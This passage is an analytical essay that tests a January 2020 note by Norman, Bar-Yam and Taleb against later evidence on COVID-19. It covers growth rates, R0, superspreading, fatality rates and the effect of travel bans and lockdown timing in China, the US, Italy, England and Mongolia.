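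Some early estimates of the virus's growth rate were too low. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, note that early studies put growth in Wuhan at 0.10 to 0.14 per day, with cases doubling in six or seven days. They combined the dates when infected travellers first reached 26 other provinces with mobile-phone data on how many people were leaving Wuhan, and estimated a growth rate of 0.29 per day. A second method gave 0.30. After allowing for changes in how hard the provinces were looking for cases, they settled on 0.21 to 0.30.

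| Estimate | Growth rate per day | Days between successive cases | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven January studies, pooled by Park and colleagues | 0.17 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Eleven European countries, early 2020 | 0.27 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Wuhan, Sanche and colleagues | 0.21–0.30 | 6–9 | 5.7 |

Later work on the gap between infections also implies a somewhat higher R0. Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2022), in *The unmitigated profile of COVID-19 infectiousness*, used only cases from before people in China changed their behaviour, and found an average gap of 9.7 days. Putting that gap and how much it varies into the formula, with the growth rate from the January studies, gives an R0 of 3.3.

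Other errors make estimates of R0 too high. Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022) report in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* that several methods tend to overestimate R0 at the start of an epidemic. Dhungel and colleagues also found signs that high estimates were more likely to be published. Correcting for this would lower their average to 1.82, although they consider that figure inconsistent with how the virus behaved in many countries.

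The note's claim was true of WHO's range and the slowest growth estimates, but not of R0 estimates in general. It still mattered for policy, because some officials kept using low values. Dhungel and colleagues point out that when England's chief medical officer spoke in March of herd immunity at 60%, this implied an R0 of no more than 2.5. Only 31% of the estimates published by then were that low.

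### Superspreading and the average

The note attributed the supposed bias to superspreading, which was certainly important. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, estimated that about 10% of cases caused 80% of infections. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, collected 60 events in which one patient had infected more than six others, 45 from the new coronavirus and 15 from SARS. The largest involved 187 infections in a Hong Kong apartment complex. They found that the probability of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size, with an exponent between 1 and 2. A distribution with such a tail has a finite average but an infinite variance, so the variance of a sample can be badly misleading.

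The tail for the new coronavirus was probably thinner than Wong and Collins reported. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission*, noticed that the two largest events in the combined list were SARS outbreaks. When they analysed the 45 events from the new virus separately, the exponent rose to between about 2.2 and 2.9, which makes the variance finite. They reached a similar conclusion from contact-tracing records of 88,527 patients in two Indian states. The distribution still appears to have a fat tail, as the note said.

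A fat tail does not by itself bias an estimate of the average. Suppose 99 of every 100 patients infect one person each and the hundredth infects 151, so that the true average is 2.5. A team that traces 20 patients at random has an 82% chance of missing every superspreader and reporting an average of 1. A team that traces exactly one superspreader reports 8.5. Across many such teams the reports average 2.5, so the method is statistically unbiased. But most teams report a number that is too low, which is a good reason to distrust a low estimate from a few patients. Norman and colleagues probably had this in mind when they wrote that the average "takes longer to converge".

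The problem applies much less to the estimates that people were using in January. All seven studies that Park and colleagues collected assumed exponential growth and used total case numbers, which include the people infected by superspreaders. The problem is more serious for contact tracing. Endo and colleagues discuss a Shenzhen study that found each patient infected an average of only 0.4 others, and they suggest that tracers may have missed superspreading events. But that study measured transmission after controls had begun, so its figure was not an estimate of R0.

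Superspreading also has a reassuring effect that the note does not mention. If a few patients cause most infections, most imported cases do not start a lasting outbreak. In the standard statistical model, with an R0 of 3 and the degree of concentration that Endo and colleagues estimated, a patient has about a 71% chance of infecting nobody. The chain of infections starting with one patient has about an 84% chance of dying out without any intervention, compared with only 6% if everybody were equally infectious. Other early studies found infections less concentrated, which would put the chance of extinction nearer 50%. In Wong and Collins's simulations, chance extinctions also kept the average outbreak smaller than a model without such variation predicted.

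### How deadly the virus was

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb distrusted the published death rates because deaths lag behind cases. This lag was real and had a large effect. Sanche and colleagues found that deaths occurred about 11 days after patients entered hospital and 16 days after their first symptoms. If cases grow at 0.17 per day, they increase nearly sevenfold in 11 days, so each day's deaths come from a much smaller group of earlier patients.

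China's case fatality rate rose as the note implied it would, from 2.3% on 11 February to 5.5% by late July, when most patients had died or recovered. Both figures come from *The IFR of the Diamond Princess has been misreported* (Shen, Van Gennep and Bar-Yam, 2020), a report from the institute that published the note.

Undetected infections caused a larger error in the opposite direction. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* that Wuhan had detected only about 5% of its infections. They used their model to estimate that about 21,000 people there caught the virus between 1 and 22 January.

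WHO's figures of 23 January give a case fatality rate of 3.1%, which can be roughly corrected for the two errors. Multiplying by almost seven to correct for the delay gives about 20%. Dividing by 20 instead, to correct for undetected infections, gives 0.15%. Making both corrections gives about 1%, a third of the published rate.

Later estimates of the infection fatality rate were mostly at or below that level. Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues (2020), in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, reviewed studies available by early March and found central estimates of around 0.6% in two peer-reviewed papers on mainland China. Estimates for Hubei and northern Italy, where outbreaks were severe, were about 3%. That summer the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted an estimate of 0.65%. Any single figure averages over enormous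 differences by age. In the studies Biggerstaff and colleagues reviewed, the rate was 0.007% for children and 1.9% to 4.6% for people in their sixties.

Shen and colleagues at Bar-Yam's institute argued for a higher fatality rate, using data from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan in February 2020 with an unusually complete count of infections. A widely cited study had used the seven deaths recorded by 3 March. Shen and colleagues pointed out that the toll had doubled by mid-April, and that 14 deaths among 696 infected people make 2.0%. They were right to update the count, but the ship's fatality rate is weak evidence about the general population. Nearly 9% of the infected people on board were 80 or older, compared with 3% of patients in the main Chinese study, although, as Shen and colleagues observe, an 80-year-old who goes on a cruise is probably healthier than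 most people of that age. With only 14 deaths, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1.1% to 3.4%. Shen and colleagues call 2.0% the "best current value" in their title, but they write in their opening paragraph that even this number rests on "manifestly invalid assumptions".

The note was therefore right that the case fatality rate would rise. It would still have misled a reader who wanted to know how dangerous it was to catch the virus, because the published rate of 3% to 4% was already several times higher than an infected person's risk of dying.

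### Infection without symptoms

Norman and colleagues did not predict that people without symptoms would spread the virus, but they warned that temperature checks might fail if this happened. Sender and colleagues later estimated that about 20% of transmission took place before the infecting patient had symptoms, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 32%. They used data on 77 pairs of patients in which one patient, ill by 17 January 2020, had infected the other. The estimate excludes people who never develop symptoms, whose number is harder to establish. On the *Diamond Princess*, about half of the infected people counted as asymptomatic, but Shen and colleagues explain that the Japanese report included people with mild symptoms and people who had not fallen ill yet in that group.

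Another reason the note's doubt about airport temperature checks was well founded is that most infected people in a growing epidemic caught the virus recently. Suppose symptoms take five days to appear and infections grow at 0.17 per day. Among everybody infected in the previous 20 days, about 59% will still have no symptoms, and even a perfect scanner would miss them. The share without symptoms was probably higher among travellers, since people who feel ill are more likely to stay at home.

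### Isolation and contact tracing

Norman and colleagues expected mass infection to overwhelm efforts to isolate patients and trace their contacts, and it did in much of Europe and America. Britain, for example, stopped routine community testing and tracing on 12 March 2020, when infections had outgrown its capacity.

South Korea did better. After a large outbreak around a church in Daegu, it tested people and traced contacts on a huge scale, and new cases fell from about 900 a day at the end of February to about 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown. People also avoided crowds and schools stayed closed, so tracing was not the only cause of the decline. In Singapore, the number of people each case infected had dropped from 1.1 to 0.7 by 14 February, according to one estimate that Biggerstaff and colleagues reviewed.

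Whether isolation can work depends on how much transmission happens before symptoms. If 20% does, and every patient isolates perfectly at the first symptom, an R0 of 3 falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. With the R0 of 5.7 that Sanche and colleagues estimated, it falls only to 1.14, and the outbreak keeps growing slowly. Real patients isolate later and less completely. Tracing helps if it is fast enough to reach contacts before they become infectious.

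The first known cases in Germany and the United States suggest that it could be fast enough. Worobey, Pekar and colleagues (2020) studied both in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*. In Bavaria, a visitor from Shanghai brought the virus to a car-parts company, where 16 employees caught it before testing and isolation apparently ended the outbreak. In Washington State, a man returned from Wuhan with the virus on 15 January, and health officials found no sign that he had infected anybody.

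Many people later believed that both efforts had failed, because the virus that spread around Seattle in February was genetically close to the Washington patient's, and the virus in northern Italy was close to the German one. To test whether the Washington patient started the Seattle outbreak, Worobey and colleagues simulated 1,000 epidemics that began with that patient, and none produced a viral family tree that matched the real one. When they used a larger set of about 1,000 virus samples, including one that fitted the theory better, only about 1% of simulations were consistent with the samples. They also estimated an 84% probability that the virus reached Germany and Italy separately from China.

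On their account, the outbreaks that lasted began with other travellers. The virus reached Italy from China around 28 January and Washington State around 1 February, and it later spread from Europe to New York. About 40,000 US residents returned from China after entry restrictions began, and screening was reportedly lax. The virus entered through undetected cases, even though officials had contained the ones they knew about.

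Luck may explain part of this. If roughly 70% of patients infect nobody, the Washington case is weak evidence that the follow-up made a difference. The Bavarian outbreak is better evidence, because it stopped after the virus had already spread to 16 people.

The note's claim about tracing holds for mass infection, the condition it specifies. In late January, however, only 29 confirmed cases were outside China, and tracing was among the most useful things a country could do. The note doesn't recommend tracing while it is still feasible. By July, Taleb and colleagues gave tracing a larger role, writing that very early lockdowns could help with "isolating and tracing the infections".

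### Whether the virus became more dangerous

Norman and colleagues warned that growing travel leads to the "selective dominance of increasingly worse pathogens". Their claim was about pathogens in general, but the coronavirus was an early chance to look for this pattern because it evolved while spreading through a highly connected world.

Each of the major variants spread faster than the one it replaced. *Reproduction Number of the Omicron Variant Triples That of the Delta Variant* bases that estimate on six studies. Omicron spread faster partly because it could infect people who already had some immunity.

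Severity, by contrast, rose and then fell. Alpha, which took over in Britain around the end of 2020, seems to have killed a larger share of the people it infected than earlier strains had. Delta, which displaced it in 2021, put patients in hospital more often than Alpha did. In the autumn of 2021, the trend seemed to support the note. Omicron then displaced Delta within weeks and was considerably milder, even after researchers allowed for protection from vaccines and earlier infections.

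The timing of deaths and transmission may explain why the disease could become either more or less severe. Sanche and colleagues estimate that patients who died did so about 20 days after infection. Sender and colleagues calculate that more than 80% of transmission happens within the first 14 days, even when nobody isolates. A patient's death therefore prevented little transmission, so natural selection put little pressure on the virus to become either milder or deadlier. In the model behind the note's claim, by contrast, the strains that spread fastest also wipe out their hosts.

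Three variants over two years are a weak test of a theory about long-run evolution, but they do not support the claim of a steady trend towards worse disease. Taleb and colleagues did not repeat the claim in that form. In July 2020 they wrote that diseases mutate, "increasing or decreasing in both lethality and contagiousness".

### Whether uncertainty makes matters worse

The note's broadest claim about the virus is that "practically all" the uncertainty made matters worse. This is correct for the growth of an early epidemic. If infections grow at a continuous rate of 20% a day for 30 days, they multiply by *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Infections then multiply by either about 20 or about 8,100, for an average of about 4,000. The average growth rate is still 20%, but uncertainty about the rate has made the expected number of infections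 about ten times as large.

In this example, though, the outcome is 20 half the time, which is far milder than 400. Uncertainty raises the average because the bad case is so extreme, but it also makes the good case better, so it doesn't mean that things will probably turn out worse than expected. A planner who cares mostly about avoiding the worst still has reason to act on the average or on something more pessimistic.

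The rule also fails once an epidemic begins to run out of people to infect. Suppose a country of 60 million people has 1,000 infections and the epidemic runs for 60 days. At 30% a day, the exponential formula gives 65 billion infections, which is impossible. A simple correction is to use a logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to the share of people already infected. This gives about 400,000 infections at 10% a day, 44 million at 20% and 60 million at 30%. If 10% and 30% are equally likely, the expected number is about 30 million, so uncertainty lowers it by almost a third compared with a known rate of 20%. This is little comfort, because most of the damage is done by that stage.

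Changes in behaviour matter sooner. Park and colleagues note that growth slows as people respond to an epidemic, and the response in China was strong. In the peer-reviewed studies that Biggerstaff and colleagues list, each case was infecting 2.3 to 2.6 others before 23 January and 0.4 to 1.0 shortly after the restrictions began. If people react once infections reach a certain level, a faster epidemic reaches that level earlier and does not necessarily end up much larger. This requires people to see infections as they happen. Deaths come about 20 days after infection. If people respond only to deaths, the delay brings back much of the effect that the note described, because in that time the epidemic multiplies by about 7 at a growth rate of 10% a day and by about 400 at 30%.

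"Practically all" is too strong for another reason. Expected deaths rise in direct proportion to the infection fatality rate, so a rate equally likely to be 0.2% or 1% gives the same expected deaths as a certain 0.6%. Uncertainty about the rate makes matters worse only if something else compounds it. In their July paper, Taleb and colleagues identify one such factor, which is that hospitals fill up. Once they are full, extra cases also harm patients with other illnesses, as happened in Lombardy and New York in the spring of 2020.

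## Could closing borders in late January have stopped the pandemic?

Norman and colleagues recommended cutting travel early because so much about the virus was uncertain, and they considered this the only approach "robust against misestimations" of its properties. Epidemiologists had modelled travel cuts for years, mainly for influenza, and most had concluded that such cuts delay an epidemic but rarely prevent it.

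### How much time a travel cut buys

Suppose infected travellers reach a country in numbers proportional to *e*<sup>*rt*</sup>, where *r* is the daily growth rate of the outbreak they come from. If the government keeps out a fraction *f* of them, a fraction 1 − *f* still arrive, and that smaller flow goes on growing at the same rate. Growth has cancelled the cut after *d* days, when (1 − *f*)*e*<sup>*rd*</sup> = 1. Solving for *d* gives the delay:

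*d* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / *r*

Halving the number of infected arrivals therefore buys one doubling time, and each further halving buys one more.

| Infected arrivals kept out | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if cases double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 days | 10 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 20 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 40 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 60 days |

An influenza model by Scalia Tomba and Wallinga follows the same pattern. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, a review, reports that travel cuts of 90%, 99% and 99.9% delayed the epidemic in that model by 11.5, 23 and 35 days.

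The formula is a problem for the note's claim of robustness, because the delay depends on how fast the virus spreads. A government that trusted the early estimates of a six- or seven-day doubling time would have expected a 90% cut to delay the epidemic by about three weeks. If cases were really doubling every three days, the delay would have been ten days. Only complete closure is robust in the note's sense, since the delay is then infinite at any growth rate.

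Complete closure is very hard to achieve, because citizens come home and lorries bring food. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, give the example of a 27-kilometre wall built in 1721 to contain the plague around Marseille. The wall failed even though people travelled far less then than they do now.

A large fall in travel had also failed to contain a pandemic in 2009, when air traffic to and from Mexico dropped by about 40% after an alert about a new H1N1 influenza. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, simulated the episode with a model of 3,362 population centres linked by flights and commuting. They estimated that the drop delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90%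 cut would have delayed it by about two weeks, and even a strong cut that began six weeks before the alert would have delayed it by less than 20 days.

Bajardi and colleagues attribute the failure to contain the virus partly to the shape of the airline network. Containing a virus at its source requires reducing travel until each infected city infects, on average, fewer than one other city. A few hubs have direct flights to so many places that an infected hub can still infect several of them even after every route has lost most of its passengers.

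### When a cut does more than delay

The formula assumes that the outbreak abroad keeps growing. If the outbreak ends, only a limited number of infected people will ever travel, and a large enough cut in travel may leave so few that all their chains of infection die out by chance.

The last few per cent of a cut in travel matter a lot. If 100 infected travellers would arrive without restrictions, then with an R0 of 3 and strong superspreading, a lasting outbreak is practically certain, even though each traveller has about an 84% chance of not starting one. A 90% cut leaves ten travellers and a 17% chance of avoiding an outbreak, while a 99% cut leaves one traveller and an 84% chance. In another influenza model in the same review, by Hollingsworth and colleagues, a 90% cut delayed the export of cases by 13 days and a 99% cut by 133 days, presumably because so few infected people still travelled.

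Measures inside the country improve the odds by making each chain of infection more likely to die out. If people reduce their contacts so that each case infects an average of 1.5 others instead of 3, the chance that a single chain dies out rises from 84% to about 93%. The chance of escaping an outbreak after a 90% travel cut then rises from 17% to about 50%. If each case infects fewer than one other person on average, travel restrictions only need to keep the number of small outbreaks manageable.

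*Why do border controls fail to stabilise epidemics?* reaches a similar conclusion using control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems stable. Border restrictions change how many infections enter a region, but not how fast infections multiply once inside. Restrictions therefore cannot stabilise a growing epidemic by themselves, although coordinated measures at home and in the places travellers come from can.

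### What the closure of Wuhan achieved

The Chinese government closed Wuhan on 23 January, three days before the date on the note. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of the closure with the global model that Bajardi's group had used for influenza. They fitted the model to the cases that had already reached other countries, which implied an R0 of about 2.6 and a doubling time of 4.2 days.

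Researchers estimated that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days, because some 7,500 people outside the city already had the virus. The closure had a larger effect abroad, where cases imported from mainland China fell by 77% in early February. But two or three weeks later, exported cases were rising again in the model as outbreaks grew in other Chinese cities, and Shanghai replaced Wuhan as the largest source.

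Chinazzi and colleagues then simulated further cuts in travel to and from mainland China, with and without a fall in transmission there. The table shows how many detected cases China would have been exporting each day by 1 March.

| Transmission in China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| Reduced by 25% | 26 | 5 |
| Reduced by 50% | under 10 | under 10 |

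A 40% travel cut combined with a modest fall in transmission did better than a 90% cut alone, which delayed the epidemic within China by at most two weeks.

In *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19*, Quilty, Diamond and colleagues (2020) examined Beijing, Chongqing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen more closely. Mobile-phone data showed that daily travel out of Wuhan fell by 92.7% after the closure of the city. By then each of the four cities probably had between 1,000 and 4,000 locally acquired infections, with wide margins of error. The simulated epidemics then followed the same course with or without the closure, and only a fall in local transmission changed it. Smaller cities received infected travellers later and may have benefited more from the closure.

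In *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus*, Anzai, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) extended the growth curve of exported cases beyond the closure of Wuhan and compared it with the cases reported outside China. The curve predicted 321 exported cases in the ten days from 28 January, but countries reported 95, a reduction of 226 (95% range 86 to 449), or 70.4%. For Japan, they estimated that this reduction lowered the probability of a major epidemic by 7 to 20 percentage points, with a median delay of two days.

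Two days is their highest estimate, for an R0 of 1.5. At an R0 of 2.2 or more, the delay was less than a day. These figures are probably too low. By the formula above, a 70.4% cut in infected arrivals should delay the epidemic by nearly nine days at their growth rate of 0.14 per day. Anzai and colleagues got a shorter delay because they reduced the daily risk of an outbreak in proportion to the fall in the overall probability of an epidemic. That probability was high with or without the cut, so it fell much less than the number of infected arrivals did. They concluded that governments should weigh travel limits against the economic damage, a kind of comparison the note had ruled out.

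### How far the virus had already spread

The virus had entered several countries unnoticed by the time their governments considered closing the borders. Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, used an updated version of the same model to estimate when each US state and 30 European countries first had ten new local infections a day. At that level an outbreak is very unlikely to die out by chance. Their central estimates were the week of 19 January for California, near the end of January for Italy, Britain, Germany and France, and the week of 2 February for New York.

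Almost nobody saw the early spread at the time. US laboratories diagnosed only 14 cases between 21 January and 23 February, excluding people the government had flown home (Schuchat, 2020, *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*). Twelve patients had arrived from China and the other two lived with a confirmed patient. But most countries were testing only people with symptoms who had a link to China, so testing could find few cases of any other kind. Davis and colleagues estimate that by 8 March the United States had detected about 9 in every 1,000 infections and Europe about 35.

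The model's dates are uncertain. For Italy, they plausibly range from the week of 6 January to the week of 30 January, and Davis and colleagues kept only simulations in which Italy's outbreak was the first in Europe. The genetic evidence suggests somewhat later dates. Worobey and colleagues estimate that the virus behind Italy's lasting outbreak arrived around 28 January, which is hard to reconcile with ten new infections a day by the end of the month.

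If the model is right, a complete closure on 26 January would probably have been too late for Italy. If the genetic estimate is right, the closure would have come two days before the traveller who started Italy's epidemic arrived, although another infected traveller might well have arrived later.

### The American and Italian bans

On 31 January President Trump barred entry to foreign nationals who had been in China during the previous two weeks. The order exempted US citizens, permanent residents and their relatives, and did not cover flights from Hong Kong and Macau. A New York Times analysis, republished by the NZ Herald, found that about 381,000 people flew directly from China to the United States in January, including about 4,000 who came from Wuhan before any health screening began. The same analysis, as quoted by PolitiFact, found that nearly 40,000 more people arrived on direct flights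 from China in the two months after the restrictions.

These figures imply that direct arrivals fell by about 95%, from 381,000 a month to about 20,000. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that arrivals from China by all routes had fallen by about 99%. If cases double every three days and the virus is not already spreading inside the country, a 95% cut delays an outbreak by 13 days and a 99% cut by 20.

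Checks on the remaining passengers were uneven. A man who flew from Beijing to Seattle at the end of February, changing planes in Tokyo and Vancouver, told The New York Times that nobody took his temperature or called him afterwards. A teacher who landed in Dallas in March spent about 40 minutes in screening, and health workers then asked her every day whether she had stayed indoors.

The ban probably reduced infections arriving by the route it covered. Davis and colleagues found that arrivals from mainland China may have started outbreaks in January but contributed little to later growth, partly because of the travel restrictions. Travel from Europe remained open, and The Intercept (2020) counted nearly 4,000 direct flights from Europe to New York's Kennedy airport and nearby Newark between 5 February and the European travel bans of mid-March, compared with a little over 600 to San Francisco.

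Italy halted flights from China at the end of January, after two tourists in Rome became its first confirmed cases on 30 January. Three weeks later it had Europe's first large outbreak. Confirmed cases rose from nine on 22 February to 76 the next day and 1,128 on 1 March, according to Di Giallonardo, Duchene and colleagues (2020) in *Genomic Epidemiology of the First Wave of SARS-CoV-2 in Italy*. They compared 651 virus genomes from Italy with samples from around the world and found 124 clusters, each probably started by a different arrival. Only 18 of the 54 clusters they could date began before the national lockdown of 8 March.

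The ban began at about the same time as the virus arrived in Italy, but it did not cause the outbreak there. It still allowed connecting flights and all travel from the rest of Europe. Davis and colleagues estimate that 72% of the early introductions to Italy came from China, but that European sources accounted for 69% of all introductions up to the end of April.

Such a delay helps only if a government uses it. If a 90% cut begins before the virus arrives, the country can expect about a tenth as many infections on any given date. A government that locks down on a fixed date then faces a much smaller epidemic, but one that waits until hospitals report a certain number of patients faces the same epidemic ten days later. Davis and colleagues found that places with fewer reported cases when they introduced distancing measures went on to have far fewer infections by July. In their simulations,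 testing people without requiring a link to China delayed the epidemic considerably. In February 2020 the United States had restricted travel but was still testing narrowly, so it wasted much of the delay that the restrictions may have produced.

### Later evidence on travel measures

Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023) summarised the published systematic reviews in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They concluded that restrictions on travellers from Wuhan probably worked for a while but could not stop the virus from reaching the rest of the world. Checking arrivals for symptoms achieved little. Tests identified more infected travellers, and quarantine probably reduced transmission if it lasted long enough, though it caused considerable economic and social harm.

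*Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* analysed more than 1,000 border closures in 2020 and 2021 and found no evidence that they slowed the spread, although national lockdowns were strongly associated with fewer cases. Most of the border closures came after the virus had arrived, when the theory predicts little benefit, so the result is weak evidence about a closure in January.

Arino and colleagues tested how the timing of a travel ban affects an epidemic by running thousands of simulations in which a virus with an R0 of 1.5 spreads from one country to another. Without restrictions, the virus infected an average of 49% of people in the second country. When that country banned travel after detecting its own first case, on about day 73, the average fell to 13%. Waiting for 11 cases at home removed most of the benefit. Bans in response to the first few cases in the country of origin reduced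 infections by more than 98%. These averages combine simulations in which the ban prevented an outbreak with others in which it made little difference.

This supports the note's advice to act before the virus is visible at home, but it also suggests that 26 January was already late. Arino and colleagues considered bans triggered by up to 100 detected cases in the country of origin, and China had reported nearly 2,000 by the day of the note. They did not fit their simulated countries to real ones, but a virus with twice the R0 would probably leave less time.

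### The worldwide closure that nobody tried

The note's language about connectivity seems closest to a coordinated closure, in which every country restricts travel from every other at the same time. That would have been broader than a ban on flights from one country, and it did not happen. By the date of the US measures, 38 countries had banned travel from China, barred noncitizens or cancelled flights, according to Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group critical of Trump. Nearly every country had some border measure by April, according to Think Global Health, but governments had acted at different times and against different places.

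A coordinated closure in the last week of January would almost certainly have been too late to confine the virus to China. Even assuming that China had halved transmission, Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that infected travellers had carried the virus abroad about 101 times by 1 February (90% range 50 to 173). If only 30 of those arrivals had happened before the borders closed, and each had the 84% chance of starting no lasting outbreak, about five would still have started one on average. The chance that none did would have been about one in 200.

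Still, five outbreaks would have been far easier to deal with than what the world faced in March. Countries that the virus had not reached could have stayed free of it for as long as their borders stayed closed, and the others could have fought their outbreaks without more infected travelers arriving. A worldwide closure would also have interrupted travel within Europe and from Europe to New York, which the bans on travel from China did not restrict.

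An influenza model gives some reason to doubt that coordination would have helped much. In *Controlling Pandemic Flu*, the number of cases worldwide differed by less than 5% between closing every city's airports at once and closing each city's airports when its own outbreak passed a threshold. But closing cities one by one works only if each city detects its outbreak in time. In early 2020 countries were missing more than nine in ten infections, so a closure that did not depend on detection could have had a larger advantage.

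The outcome would then have depended on what governments did inside their borders. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that SARS was containable in 2003 largely because few infections came from people without symptoms. SARS-CoV-2 was harder to find, so eliminating it would have taken widespread testing or broad limits on contact. China suppressed its outbreak within weeks, but it is unclear how many other governments could have done so in February. If the epidemic had kept growing in even one country, the others would have had to keep their borders closed or quarantine travellers from that country, and the first vaccines were almost a year away.

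We cannot judge from the bans that governments imposed how likely a worldwide closure was to succeed. Italy's ban covered one country of origin and came at about the same time as the virus, so its failure is weak evidence about closing every route. The places that closed early and stayed nearly free of the virus were mostly islands or had few entry points, so their success does not show that the same policy would have worked across Europe's land borders. Norman and colleagues had better support for asking for changes in social behaviour alongside limits on travel, since that combination consistently does better in the models. The models do not support the claim that reducing connectivity works regardless of how the virus behaves.

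## What did places that acted early gain, and what did it cost?

In 2020, acting early meant January in some places and March in others. Mongolia and Taiwan took emergency measures in January, when they had few or no cases. In England, the dispute is about whether the government should have locked down a week sooner in March, when the virus was already spreading widely. The evidence that an earlier March lockdown would have saved lives is fairly strong, while the evidence for acting in January is thinner but encouraging. Neither body of evidence shows that the note's reasoning persuaded any government, and the dates suggest it did not.

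### One week in March

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated how a different lockdown date would have changed the epidemic in England. Their model simulates people moving through the stages of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital wards. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys from seven regions, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

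Locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down one week later would have increased them to 132,800. Ending the lockdown two weeks later would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths by December.

A week mattered so much because the epidemic was growing exponentially. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, infections multiply 3.2 to 3.7 times in a week.

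In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) based their estimate almost entirely on the arithmetic of exponential growth. They found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first, grew by about 6% a day after the government's advice, and fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. If the advice and the lockdown had both come a week earlier, the 21% growth would have lasted seven fewer days. Since 1.21<sup>7</sup> is about 3.8, total cases by 1 June would have been 74% lower. Arnold and colleagues estimated that this would have prevented about 34,000 deaths.

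They also calculated that England could have reached its 1 June case numbers after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. Cases that fall by 4% a day take about 33 days to shrink by a factor of 3.8, and an earlier lockdown would have avoided those days. This is the best argument that early action can be cheaper as well as safer, although it assumes the government would have lifted the lockdown at the same number of cases.

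Both models assume that people would have responded the same way to the same measures a week earlier, when fewer people had died. Simmons, a writer at The Spectator, objects that in the prominent British models only restrictions, not people's own caution, could bring infections down. Arnold and colleagues' results give this objection some support. In their best-fitting versions, the growth of confirmed cases slowed between 20 and 23 March, only days after the government's advice. Most people tested were hospital patients or health workers, and patients often reach hospital more than a week after infection. Many people therefore probably cut their contacts before the government asked them to.

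If news of the growing outbreak caused that change, an earlier order would not have made it happen sooner, and the models' estimates of the gain are too high. But an earlier order would still have closed schools, pubs and offices, no matter how worried people were.

Knock and colleagues' estimate became the best-known number in Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the summary's claim that modelling had "established" this. It also pointed out that the modellers had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier along with the lockdown. The Inquiry's secretary, in *Ben Connah to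 Ed Humpherson*, accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late.

In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the Inquiry's chair, Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month". She believes that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary. Arnold and colleagues' growth rates make it doubtful that the lockdown would have been unnecessary, because cases still grew by 6% a day under the voluntary measures, doubling about every 12 days. Starting those measures in February would have given the government a lot more time, but to avoid a lockdown it would have had to use that time to build up something else, such as testing and contact tracing.

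The models of the first wave also do not show how many of the lives saved would have been lost later. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. They estimate that each case infected 0.88 others during England's November lockdown, but that without immunity from the first wave the figure would have been 1.05, and infections would have kept growing. After an earlier first lockdown, England would have needed earlier or stricter measures that autumn to keep the gains. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* explains that the Inquiry does not suggest Britain's total toll of 227,000 would have been lower.

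### Mongolia

Mongolia comes closest to a test of the note's advice, because it acted in the same week and had no coast to protect it. It is a lower-middle-income country of about 3.3 million people between China and Russia. Its State Emergency Commission imposed emergency rules on 24 January 2020, two days before the note's date, according to *COVID-19 and public health efforts in Mongolia* (Bayasgalan, Anuurad and Byambaa, 2020). Every school and university closed, and 17 television channels broadcast lessons. On 1 February the government closed the land crossings with China, except for emergencies. It then cancelled Lunar New Year celebrations, shut roads between cities, and flew citizens home from China, South Korea and Japan and quarantined them for 14 days.

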